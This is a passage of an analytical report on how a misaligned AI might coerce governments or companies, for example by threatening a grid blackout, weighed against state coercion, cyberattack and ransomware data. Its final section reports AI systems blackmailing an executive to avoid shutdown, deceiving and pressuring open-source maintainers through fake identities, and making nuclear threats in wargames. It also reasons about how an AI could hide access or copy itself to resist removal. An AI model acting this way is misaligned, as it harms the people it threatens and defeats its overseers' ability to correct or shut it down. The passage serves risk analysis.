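- A state that makes a compellent demand rarely has its survival at stake, so the target doubts that it would accept those costs.

The first reason applies fairly well to a blackout, since causing one would not in itself give the AI chips or get a law passed. The second applies less well because an AI might not care about sanctions or its reputation among governments, though it would have reason to fear a determined effort to find and remove it. The third is consistent with the earlier point that a threat is more believable from an AI facing shutdown than from one that wants to grow.

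In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser argue that neither side's statistics test nuclear threats, because both sides count many confrontations in which one state had nuclear weapons but nobody threatened to use them. Downes and Glaser found only ten demands since 1945 that were backed by an open or tacit nuclear threat. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat against Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. That is a success rate of 30 percent, but with so few cases, the result is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent.

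They also explain why a terrifying weapon may make little difference to the outcome of a crisis. If both sides know about the weapon from the start, those who fear it most will avoid the confrontation or back out early. Those who remain are committed enough to face it, and the outcome depends on what each side learns about the other's determination during the crisis. But if the threat is a surprise, the target has not yet taken the weapon into account, and a large advantage in destructive power is more likely to make it give in. Their clearest example is Japan in 1945.

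The same reasoning could apply to the grid scenario. Officials who had known for months that an AI could black out the region would have considered this before ordering a shutdown, so repeating the threat might not move them. They might be much easier to frighten if they first learned of the danger from the AI's message. The comparison is loose, because Japan was already losing a war when the threat came, but it does give officials a reason to find out what an AI can damage before they confront it.

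### Taking without asking

States sometimes take what they want without demanding it. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized territory, but only 13 in which a public threat made a state hand territory over.

These are counts of gains, so they don't show that a land grab is more likely to succeed than a threat. They are also hard to compare with the 123 episodes in Sechser's data that involved territory, which include failed threats and demands that an opponent withdraw its troops from disputed land. Still, a ratio of almost nine to one suggests that studies of threats leave out the main way states have taken land from each other.

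Altman's book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice about the book, states before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas, while today they more often seize a small area and then try to avoid a war. This kind of seizure, known as a fait accompli, has become the most common form of conquest, but it is risky, and many wars since 1945 began because a state misjudged what its opponent would tolerate.

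A challenger that takes something doesn't need the target to cooperate or to believe a promise. It only has to deter the target from taking back what it seized. For an AI, that could mean copying itself onto other people's servers and then threatening a blackout if anyone removed the copies. Officials waiting for a demand for compute would never receive one. But an AI that wanted a law protecting it could not get one by breaking into a computer. It would have to persuade, deceive or threaten lawmakers.

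### Choosing a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar past cases. Analysts can use it as a starting point before considering the details of a new case. The table lists the main candidate base rates.

| Cases | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sechser: 210 compellent threats | Full compliance | 41% |
| Jakobsen: 37 Western attempts | Lasting compliance | 14% |
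| Jakobsen: the same 37 | Lasting or temporary compliance | 41% |
| George and Simons: 7 American attempts | Clearly effective | 29% |
| Art and Cronin: 15 American cases | Complete success | 0% |
| Downes and Glaser: 10 nuclear compellent threats | Plausible success | 30% |
| Huth and Russett: 58 crises | Deterrence held | 59% |
| Danilovic: crises among great powers | Deterrence held | 50% |
| Lebow and Stein: 10 of the deterrence cases | Deterrence held | 20% at most |

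For a demand to act, an analyst could reasonably start with a chance of success anywhere from about 15 to 40 percent. The higher figure suits a demand that an AI could benefit from even if people soon reversed the concession. For a demand to refrain, the conventional starting point is 50 to 60 percent, but Lebow and Stein's count is a good reason not to rely on it heavily. The difference between the two ranges is smaller than the uncertainty about either, so officials shouldn't base their response on it.

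None of these rates transfers directly to an AI. The challengers were all states, with territory and armies that the target or its allies could threaten in return. The targets were states or armed groups, but an AI might threaten a utility, which has no army and must answer to its customers. It is unclear whether that would make the utility more likely to give in.

Challengers could differ even more in how they choose their threats. Governments make these threats only a few times a year because failing in public hurts them. Two AIs with the same access to the grid could have very different success rates. One that could send a thousand messages for almost nothing might threaten everyone and accept a very low success rate, while a more patient one might study its targets, ask only for what it expected to get, and succeed most of the time.

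The compliance rates also don't measure how often giving in was the better choice. To use the compliance condition, a government has to estimate p, the chance of a blackout if it refuses, and r, the chance of one if it complies. It can't get either estimate from a compliance rate of 41 percent, because some targets give in to bluffs and others refuse threats that the challenger then carries out.

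## How often cyberattacks and ransomware have extracted concessions

A misaligned AI would reach a power grid through computer networks, as hackers do. States have seldom won political concessions by hacking one another, but ransomware gangs collect hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### Hacking between states

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness keep the main record of state hacking, the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset. It lists publicly reported cyber operations between rival states and leaves out ordinary crime. One entry can cover a long campaign of many intrusions. For each operation, the researchers record the method, the target, the severity and whether the target made an observable concession.

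The 2018 book *Cyber Strategy* found that 11 of 192 operations (5.7 percent) produced a concession. A 2019 Cato Institute paper by Valeriano and Jensen again found 11, this time among 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. These concessions were temporary at most, and in each case the challenger was also using diplomacy, sanctions or military threats. According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, the 2022 version of the dataset covers 433 incidents up to 2020, with concessions in 2.8 percent, or about 12. The rate fell mainly because the researchers added more operations, while the number of concessions barely changed.

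These percentages aren't directly comparable to Sechser's much higher 41 percent for compellent threats, because Sechser counted only cases in which a state made an explicit demand, while the cyber dataset includes operations that demanded nothing. In *Cyber Strategy*, a critical review of the book, Newsome (2018) objects that most of these states never expected to change anyone's behavior. Spying, which is usually meant to go unnoticed, makes up 61 percent of the dataset's 2022 version. If all 12 concessions followed the other 39 percent of operations, the rate for those operations would be about 7 percent. If all 12 followed the most damaging kind of attack, which degrades or destroys systems, the rate for that kind would be about 26 percent. Even that group includes sabotage with no demand attached, such as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program.

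Newsome also questions how the researchers judged success. In 2014 hackers damaged Sony Pictures' network and demanded that it withhold a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. Cinema chains gave in, and Sony canceled the planned release but later put the film online. The book counts this as a failure because North Korea did not get the outcome it wanted. A stricter or looser rule would change only a few cases, but that would noticeably affect the results because there are only about a dozen successes.

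The dataset is least useful for judging large threats. No incident in it scores above six on its ten-point severity scale. Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, but power returned within hours and the hackers made no demand. No state in the data has threatened to cause a long regional blackout by hacking unless its demands were met.

Theory gives some reason to expect such threats to fail anyway. In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, Borghard and Lonergan (2017) examined whether cyber operations can meet the usual requirements of coercion. They concluded that cyber power has limited coercive effect alone and is more useful when combined with other pressure. Of the six strategies they compared, they expected states to get results from wearing down an opponent's systems, blocking its military plans or disabling its leaders' ability to command.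 They thought punishing a population was unlikely to work, and an AI that threatened a blackout would be using that strategy.

Their conclusion rests partly on the technology of the time, when most cyberattacks did modest and temporary damage. A later article, *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky 2023), adds that sanctions and bombing often fail too, so hacking's poor record is not unusual. It also suggests that a state may choose hacking to avoid stronger action, and that a target who realizes this has less reason to give in. An AI might have no stronger action available, so the same choice would reveal less about its determination.

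### Proving a hold on a system

A hacker who threatens someone has to show that the threat is real, but the proof can help the target remove it. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, telling an opponent what you can do is likely to make them patch the flaw you meant to use. Keeping the capability hidden doesn't work either, because, as an article in War on the Rocks puts it, "secrets cannot coerce." A hacker may lose access to a network after demonstrating it once, whereas an army can parade a tank without making it less dangerous.

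The attacker's access usually fades over weeks or months, though. Healey (2023), in *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing*, points out that developers needed two weeks to write fixes for Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, and that many systems were still vulnerable a year later. Organizations take an average of 75 days to contain a breach after detecting it. Three months after the discovery of a Russian intrusion into American government networks in late 2020, officials could say only that they had "largely" removed it. Engineers who had just received a blackout threat would presumably work faster than the average company, but they might still miss a deadline a few days away.

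A slow decline in access weakens a deterrent threat more than a compellent threat with a short deadline. In the $10 billion blackout example, complying was worth $3 billion to the government and cost it $2.5 billion. Suppose the AI proves its access, and engineers then have a 10 percent chance each week of finding and removing it. With a one-week deadline, complying is worth $2.7 billion, so the government still gives in. With a two-week deadline, complying is worth only $2.43 billion, so the government refuses. An AI that wants to forbid its own shutdown for six months has only about a 6 percent chance of keeping its access that long. Its operators can obey the demand while they look for the access, unless the AI also forbids them to inspect the grid.

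A deterrent threat may need less proof than a compellent one. Healey cites President Biden's warning that Vladimir Putin knew the United States had significant cyber capabilities but did not know exactly what they were. A vague warning can discourage someone from acting without revealing a particular flaw. It is much less likely to make officials hand over computing capacity by a deadline, since they would want evidence that refusing was dangerous. An AI that makes a compellent demand is therefore more likely to have to reveal something, but doing so harms it less if it needs the access for only a few days.

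The AI loses this advantage if it wants something people can take back, such as a protective law, because it then needs lasting access. It could keep some access secret, in line with the Belfer Center proposal's recommendation to reveal one technique selectively. But officials who knew of only one route into the grid might close it and believe they had removed the danger.

Experiments give a little evidence on how people respond to cyber threats before anything is damaged. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a wargame called Tantalus, which 1,090 people played in 394 games. Players chose an action, received any threats from the other players, and could then change their minds. Threats of cyberattack changed their plans less often than nuclear threats did. Booth and Reddie infer that players did not doubt that the other side could carry out a cyberattack,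 but saw it as less serious. The study concerns only deterrence, and because it compares cyberattack with nuclear war, it does not show how well threatening a utility with a long blackout would work.

### Ransomware hurts first and bargains afterward

Ransomware gangs largely avoid the problem of revealing their access. They break into a network and encrypt the victim's files before the victim learns of the attack, then offer to sell the key. Repairing the flaw that let the gang in does not decrypt the files. The demand is compellent because the harm is meant to last until the victim pays. Many gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it, and some now skip the encryption.

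A blackout would give an AI less leverage than ransomware would, because a utility can often restore power without the attacker's help. Nobody can guess an encryption key, but crews can operate grid equipment by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015. To keep the power off, an AI would have to keep its access or damage equipment, which it could not then repair.

#### How many victims pay

The longest series of payment rates comes from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to ransomware. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, published by its parent company, Veeam, shows that the share of Coveware's clients who paid fell from about 77 percent in 2019 to 49 percent in 2021 and 24 percent in 2025. A later edition (2026) reports a record low of 19 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The rate rose to just over 20 percent in the third quarter, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom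 Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

Veeam says that this casework is not a representative sample. A victim who hires a response company has expert advice and often insurance, while a small firm that pays quietly on the first day may never appear in anyone's figures. Veeam also sells backup software, so it has an interest in persuading people that paying is unwise. Other companies use different methods:

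| Data | Who is counted | Latest share paying | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its own clients | A little over 20% (third quarter of 2026) | About 77% (2019) |
| GuidePoint | Its own negotiations | Just under 21% (third quarter of 2026) | 50% (a year earlier) |
| Chainalysis | Victims, using payments traced on blockchains | About 28% (2025) | 78.9% (2022) |
| Sophos | Surveyed organizations whose data attackers encrypted | 48% (2026) | Roughly 50% (four-year average) |

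The sharp fall in GuidePoint's payment rate is based on only 29 negotiations, up from 18 a year earlier. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, notes that these cases lean toward severe attacks, in which victims are more likely to consider paying. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* reports that the payment rate measured by Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, fell from 62.8 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2025. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the number of attacks gangs claimed rose by half in the same year. The true drop in the payment rate may be smaller, because gangs sometimes exaggerate or invent victims and payments can take many months to trace.

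Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is the exception. About half the victims in its survey whose data was encrypted paid, much as in earlier years. The other figures may have fallen partly because more gangs now steal data without encrypting it. Coveware's clients pay less often after such attacks (15 percent did in the second quarter of 2026). Victims who cannot use their computers may be nearly as likely to pay as before.

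Total ransom payments have fallen much less than the share of victims who pay. According to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*, Chainalysis traced $1.1 billion in payments for 2023 and regards its totals as conservative. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives $892 million for 2024 and about $820 million for 2025. Chainalysis expected the 2025 figure to rise to $900 million as it traced more payments. Gangs have made up for refusals by attacking more victims and collecting more from those who pay. Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026. A gang that attacks hundreds of victims can sustain itself even if only one in five pays.

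### Why some victims pay

A ransom is usually a single, limited sum that the victim can compare with its losses. The median payment among Coveware's clients in the third quarter of 2026 was $400,000, and about half of the paying organizations in the Sophos survey negotiated the demand down. In 2023 the casino company Caesars reportedly paid $15 million, while its competitor MGM refused to pay and estimated its losses at more than $100 million. Executives still cite this pair as proof that paying is cheaper, but Ray Umerley, Coveware's security chief, calls the comparison "apples to avocados" because the gangs had taken different data and disrupted different systems. The comparison also leaves out F, the expected cost of later demands. In a survey that Veeam cites, 69 percent of organizations that paid said attackers had hit them more than once. Paying may not have caused the later attacks,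 since companies with poor security are more likely to be attacked repeatedly whether or not they pay.

Most victims can also pay quickly and without asking the public. A few executives, their insurer and their lawyers can approve a cryptocurrency transfer within hours. They may even be paying for secrecy. Public bodies pay too, and in the Sophos survey 72 percent of state and local government bodies did, more than in any other sector, compared with only 32 percent of retailers. The percentages alone don't explain the difference, but a town that has lost its emergency dispatch system may be less able to wait. The result suggests that being able to approve payment quickly and needing the service urgently matter more than private ownership.

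The harm must also be reversible, and this condition has the best support. Veeam traces two-thirds of decisions to pay to backups that were missing or did not work. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) finds that a disproportionate share of payments goes to groups that encrypt systems, not to those that only steal data. A victim can test a key on a few files soon after receiving it, but nobody can verify that a thief has deleted every copy of a document. Even with a working key, recovery is often incomplete. It takes Coveware's clients eight days on average, and Veeam's survey found that only 10 percent of organizations that paid recovered more than 90 percent of their data.

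The gang Cl0p's threats to publish stolen data quickly became less effective. In 2023 it stole files through a flaw in the file-transfer product GoAnywhere, and close to 20 percent of more than 100 victims paid. A few months later it stole files from more than 2,000 organizations through another product, MOVEit, and about 2.5 percent paid. When it exploited a third product in 2024, no victims paid. Veeam attributes the decline to victims learning that they gained little by paying. Because the same gang made much the same threat each time, this decline is better evidence of learning than a fall in the average payment rate across all gangs.

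Finally, a gang needs a reputation for keeping its promises to victims who pay. Responders regarded the Dharma ransomware, which its makers supplied to many criminal groups, as fairly reliable, which gave victims some basis for estimating r, the chance of harm despite compliance. But a reputation can rest on promises that nobody has checked. When police took over the LockBit gang's servers in 2024, investigators found that it had not intentionally deleted any stolen data since 2022, although victims had paid it to do so. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) says many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because they assumed it had a financial interest in keeping its word.

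A gang that means to keep its promise can also fail to protect a victim. In June 2026 the group Icarus stole customer data from the software company Klue, and Klue reportedly paid to have it deleted. Another group then turned out to have samples of the data and threatened Klue's customers. Later that year, leaked messages from the Silent Ransom Group named several victims that had paid to keep their breaches secret.

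### Four attacks on essential services

Four large attacks show how these conditions work when many people depend on the victim.

| Attack | Demand and deadline | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, May 2021 | 75 bitcoin, then about $4.4 million; no widely reported deadline | The company paid within about a day | Fuel deliveries stopped for almost a week; American authorities later seized most of the bitcoin |
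| Health Service Executive, Ireland, May 2021 | About $20 million; the gang later set a date for publishing data | The government refused | The gang gave away the key; full recovery took about four months |
| Government of Costa Rica, April–May 2022 | $10 million, later $20 million; in May the gang gave it a week | Two successive presidents refused | The gang published data; tax and customs systems were down for weeks |
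| Change Healthcare, United States, February 2024 | $22 million; no widely reported deadline | The parent company paid | A second gang demanded money for the same data |

Colonial Pipeline supplied almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The DarkSide gang had encrypted its business computers, and the company shut down the pipeline to keep the attack from spreading. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, approved the ransom payment quickly because he did not know how bad the damage was or how long recovery would take. The ransom was small compared with the cost of a long shutdown. But the gang's decryption tool was so slow that the company relied heavily on its own backups, and the payment may not have brought the fuel back much sooner.

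Ireland refused a larger demand even though hospitals had to cancel appointments and work on paper. Six days after the attack, the Conti gang handed over the decryption key for free but still threatened to publish patients' data. Its reasons are unclear, although the attack had drawn much attention from police and the public. A consultants' review for the health service found that the key had mattered because much of the data existed only in backups that might not have been complete. Ireland's refusal therefore turned out better than officials could have expected, and it would be risky to assume that another challenger would relent.

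In Costa Rica, Conti attacked the finance ministry and then other public bodies. After the outgoing president refused to pay, the gang doubled its ransom demand, urged citizens to pressure the government and said it wanted to overthrow it. These threats made paying more humiliating, much as Schelling expected public pressure to do. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on his first day in office. The security firm AdvIntel argued that Conti was breaking up and wanted publicity more than money. If so, the gang may have had little interest in a deal, which makes the case weak evidence that governments resist serious demands.

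Change Healthcare is the clearest example of a failed assurance. It handled payments and prescriptions for a large part of the American health system, and its shutdown left pharmacies and doctors unable to process claims. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million to the ALPHV gang, which its chief executive, Andrew Witty, later confirmed to the Senate. ALPHV supplied the ransomware, but a partner had carried out the break-in and held the stolen data. According to the partner, ALPHV kept the whole payment. ALPHV then posted a fake notice that police had seized its website, and shut down.

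The partner still had the data, and in April another gang, RansomHub, posted samples and demanded another payment. UnitedHealth eventually estimated that the breach affected about 190 million people. The company had paid the group that made the threat, but that group did not control everyone who could carry it out. If an AI had several copies, a government could likewise concede to one and still be threatened by another.

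Both companies paid and both governments refused, which fits the idea that private victims give in more easily. But four famous cases can't establish that, and the Sophos survey suggests the opposite. National governments also differ from the local bodies in that survey. A president who pays criminals has to defend the decision to the whole country, while a town council that pays may attract little notice.

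### Laws against paying

If victims could not pay, gangs would have less reason to attack them. In the compliance condition, a ban on payment adds legal penalties to C, but its main purpose is to convince challengers that the target will refuse, so that they never make the threat.

The United Kingdom has proposed one of the broadest bans. In January 2025 the government began consulting on a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water companies. Central government departments already had a policy of not paying. In July 2025 the government said it would go ahead, with support from almost three-quarters of respondents. Other businesses would have to notify the authorities before paying, so that officials could advise them and warn them if a payment might break sanctions. The plan needed legislation before it could take effect.

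Narrower bans came earlier in the United States. In 2021, North Carolina barred its state and local governments from paying ransoms or negotiating with attackers. Florida passed a similar ban on payments in 2022. In 2023, dozens of countries in the American-led International Counter Ransomware Initiative pledged that their central governments would not pay. Since May 2025, Australia has instead required larger businesses to report any ransom payment within 72 hours.

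There is little evidence on whether banning ransom payments reduces attacks. Attackers often break into whatever they can reach and may not know the local law. Payment rates have also fallen in places without a ban, so a decline in Florida or North Carolina would show little about the effect of their bans unless researchers compared them with similar states without one. Conti attacked Ireland and Costa Rica even though neither had shown any willingness to pay. In 2024, the Institute for Security and Technology's Ransomware Task Force advised against an immediate general ban because many organizations were not ready to recover without paying.

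Italy's 1991 law against paying kidnappers is an older comparison for a ban on ransomware payments. It required the authorities to freeze the assets of victims' families. Kidnappings for ransom became rare in the following years, but they had been falling since the late 1970s, and police were also catching more kidnappers. Critics argued that some families avoided the police so that they could still pay. A ransomware ban could likewise lead victims to hide their payments, which would lower the recorded payment rate whether or not fewer victims actually paid.

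A ban is also least credible where the harm is greatest. If a water company faced weeks without service, ministers would come under pressure to make an exception, and a challenger might count on that. The current proposals mainly concern ransoms paid in money, so the law might not cover a company that gave an AI free use of its servers or signed a contract promising not to interfere with it.

### Comparing a ransom with compute or legal cover

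Demands for compute or legal cover meet fewer of these conditions than a ransom does.

| Condition | Compute | Legal cover |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded price | The AI can name an amount, but the effect on its later power is hard to price | The cost depends on how long the protection lasts and what it prevents |
| Authority to comply in private | One cloud company could agree | An executive could sign a contract, but a legislature votes in public |
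| Quick compliance | Hours for existing servers, much longer for new data centers | Possible for a contract or permit, unlikely for a law |
| Reversible harm | Yes, if the AI can end the blackout and has not damaged equipment | The same |
| Reputation for delivering | None at first | None at first |

The closest match to a ransom is a demand that one company provide a modest amount of existing computing capacity in exchange for ending a blackout already under way. That company might not be suffering itself, but its customers might push it to agree. Umerley has seen gangs pressure a victim's clients, and some large clients have helped pay the ransom. A demand for a protective law looks more like the public demands on Costa Rica, but it would be harder to meet because many people would have to vote for the law.

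Compute is also easier to take back than money. A gang that has received cryptocurrency can usually keep it, although Colonial Pipeline's attackers lost most of theirs. A company that provides servers can switch them off once engineers have removed the AI from the grid. The AI would have to maintain the threat for as long as it needed the servers, or copy itself somewhere the company could not reach while it still had them.

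## How AI systems have used and answered threats so far

In almost all the extortion described so far, people chose the victims and decided how much to demand. Evidence about threats that AI systems themselves make comes mainly from tests and simulations, along with two cases in which AI agents pressured volunteers who maintain free software.

### A secret and a five o'clock deadline

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of how AI systems might act against the organizations using them. According to beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, which reproduces the study's highlights, researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. They gave the models harmless business goals and let them send emails and read sensitive information. They then tested what the models would do if their company planned to replace them or changed direction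 in a way that conflicted with those goals.

In the main scenario, a model manages a company's email and learns that an executive named Kyle Johnson is having an affair and is going to wipe the model at five o'clock that afternoon. In one run, Claude wrote to Johnson that his wife and the board would receive details of the affair if he went ahead. The message ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

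By the test given earlier, this demand is close to compellent, because Johnson has to call off something he has already scheduled, and do so by a deadline. The wording of such a demand can easily obscure this. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison quotes Anthropic's account of an earlier version, in which Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair "if the replacement goes through." That sounds like a demand to refrain from acting, but the engineer would have had to cancel a replacement already planned.

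The compliance condition looks different for Johnson than for a government. Leaving a misaligned AI running would mostly harm his company, so C is small for him, while H could include the loss of his marriage and his job. This makes a private threat to one person more dangerous than its size suggests. On the other hand, the model would still know about the affair after he canceled the wipe, so r and F are both high. A company that pays a thief to delete stolen data is in much the same position.

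No real person had to answer the message, so the study measured how often models made a threat, not how often such a threat would work.

VentureBeat reports that leading models resorted to blackmail at rates of 65 to 96 percent when they faced both replacement and a conflict with their goals. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, 96 percent, while GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta reached 80 percent and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent. OpenAI's o3 often misunderstood the original scenario, so it was tested in a simplified one, where it blackmailed in 9 percent of runs.

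These rates depend heavily on how the researchers built the scenario. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic deliberately limited the models' choices, and that leading models would normally refuse harmful requests. In the earlier test of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that the model preferred to email pleas to decision-makers when it had that option, making the same request as in the blackmail message but without a threat.

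In one variation, researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the difference may have other causes, but it suggests that a model could look safer in a test than it would be in use.

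In two other scenarios in the study, the model could achieve its goal without anyone's consent, so its actions were force rather than coercion. In one, models leaked defense blueprints to a competitor whose goals matched their own. In the other, the executive was trapped in an overheating server room, and many models canceled the emergency alert that would have saved him. The second scenario is the closest the study came to infrastructure, because the model controlled a safety system, but it is also the most artificial.

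Anthropic reported in 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had a blackmail rate of zero in this test. That result doesn't cover other developers' models. The scenario has been public since 2025, so newer models may recognize it or have learned from descriptions of it. The result is good evidence that training can remove this particular behavior, but weaker evidence about what the same models would do in an unfamiliar situation.

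### Pressure on two software maintainers

In July 2026 a newer Claude model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a challenge in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had deliberately left the internet connection on and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In one run, the model tried to solve the challenge by slipping malicious code into a public software project. Changes to such a project need a maintainer's approval, so the model created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code.

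The maintainer refused. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the attempts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

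The agent wanted the maintainer to approve something, so its demand was compellent in form: the maintainer had to act to meet it. But the agent threatened no harm, so this was deception rather than coercion. Because the maintainer lost nothing by refusing, the refusal is poor evidence of how people would respond to a threatened blackout.

AISI attributes the behavior mainly to the agent's persistence with a difficult task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the intended limits. The mistake is only part of the explanation, because the agent did the same in other runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

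It is unclear whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real" (GitHub hosts the project), but the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI later replayed the incident in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, the model would usually say, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," it still attacked in 3 of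 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in five of the six other models they tested. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. They think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results.

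A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the evidence in either direction. In the blackmail study, a model behaved better when it thought it was in a test. Mythos 5, however, frequently justified attacking its targets by reasoning that they were simulated, often with poor grounds for thinking so. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants.

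Officials facing an AI that threatened a power grid would probably ask whether it would stop once they complied. If the system reasoned differently when pursuing its goal than when answering questions, a sensible answer would tell them little about whether it would stop. They would learn more from what it had done under similar pressure.

In the AISI test, an agent also left account details and instructions in public for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. This gives some support to the worry that a promise from one copy of an AI might not bind the others, because copies could pass on their access.

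The other maintainer case happened in February 2026, outside any test. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it under the project's rules on AI contributions. By his account, the agent then published a blog post accusing him by name of prejudice and insecurity. In a dataset of incidents from everyday use, Milli Chronicle (2026) lists Rathbun among the agents that tried to influence or pressure people.

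The attack did not get the change into Matplotlib, and the agent later posted an apology. Its anonymous operator said they had not told it to write the attack, but it is hard to know how much their general instructions encouraged it.

Rathbun apparently wanted Shambaugh to reverse his decision, which would make the demand compellent. But it published the attack without first offering to withhold it, and it did not promise to remove the post if he gave in. Accepting the code would not have undone the damage to his reputation, so he had little reason to comply. The post might have worked better as deterrence, by warning other maintainers not to reject the agent's code, but nothing indicates that the agent planned this.

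### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Models have made many more threats against each other. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which their developers have since replaced with more capable ones.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

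Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included warnings and the forward deployment of nuclear weapons as well as strikes. When one side used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only 18 percent of the time, or 14 percent in a separate count of 28 such turns.

Payne concludes that nuclear escalation worked more as compellence than as deterrence, because it gained territory but did not frighten opponents into retreat. He uses "compellence" more broadly than Schelling did. The game's rules automatically moved territory toward the side that took the more extreme action, so the loser did not have to agree to anything. These gains were closer to taking territory by force.

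#### Conditional threats

Payne found 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that." Opponents de-escalated on the next turn in 77 cases (27 percent) and maintained or increased their level of violence in the other 208. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34, but their success rates were almost the same, at 27 and 29 percent.

Payne counted deterrent demands (to refrain) and compellent demands (to act) together, so these figures cannot show whether one kind worked better than the other. GPT-5.2 made a deterrent demand when it warned one opponent against "further territorial advances." Gemini made a compellent demand when it told another opponent to "immediately cease all operations" or face a nuclear attack on its cities.

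Payne counts a threat as successful only if the opponent de-escalates, which suits compellent threats but not deterrent ones. An opponent that stops advancing but keeps fighting at the same level has complied with a warning not to advance, yet Payne would count that warning as a failure. The true success rate of the deterrent threats could therefore be well above 27 percent. It could also be lower, since some opponents may have de-escalated for reasons unrelated to the threat.

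GPT-5.2 often failed to act on its threats, and its opponents noticed. Claude made fewer threats and followed through on them more often. Its opponents therefore took its warnings more seriously, but they were not much more likely to retreat on the next turn. A higher p was not enough to meet the compliance condition, perhaps because the models saw no benefit in giving in.

#### Why nobody conceded

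The 30 options included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but no model ever chose one. Models de-escalated only by using less violence. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times.

Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made models unable to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The design of the games offers a simpler explanation. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and a player that fell far enough behind was eliminated. Only one of the seven scenarios was explicitly winner-take-all, but several included warnings that backing down would make allies defect or invite challenges around the world. In effect, the instructions set F very high. Nothing in the rules made an opponent ease off after a concession, so complying offered little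 protection.

A misaligned AI in a dispute over a power grid might have more to gain from a deal than the players in Payne's games did, so those games don't show that AI systems never back down. But assuming that they will back down would be just as risky, because an AI that believed people would delete it whatever it did would be in much the same position as Payne's players.

#### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though half of them ended well before the deadline because one side had won. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself. The average action is on a scale where 80 is a full conventional assault, 125 is a nuclear warning and 450 is the first use of a nuclear weapon.

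| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
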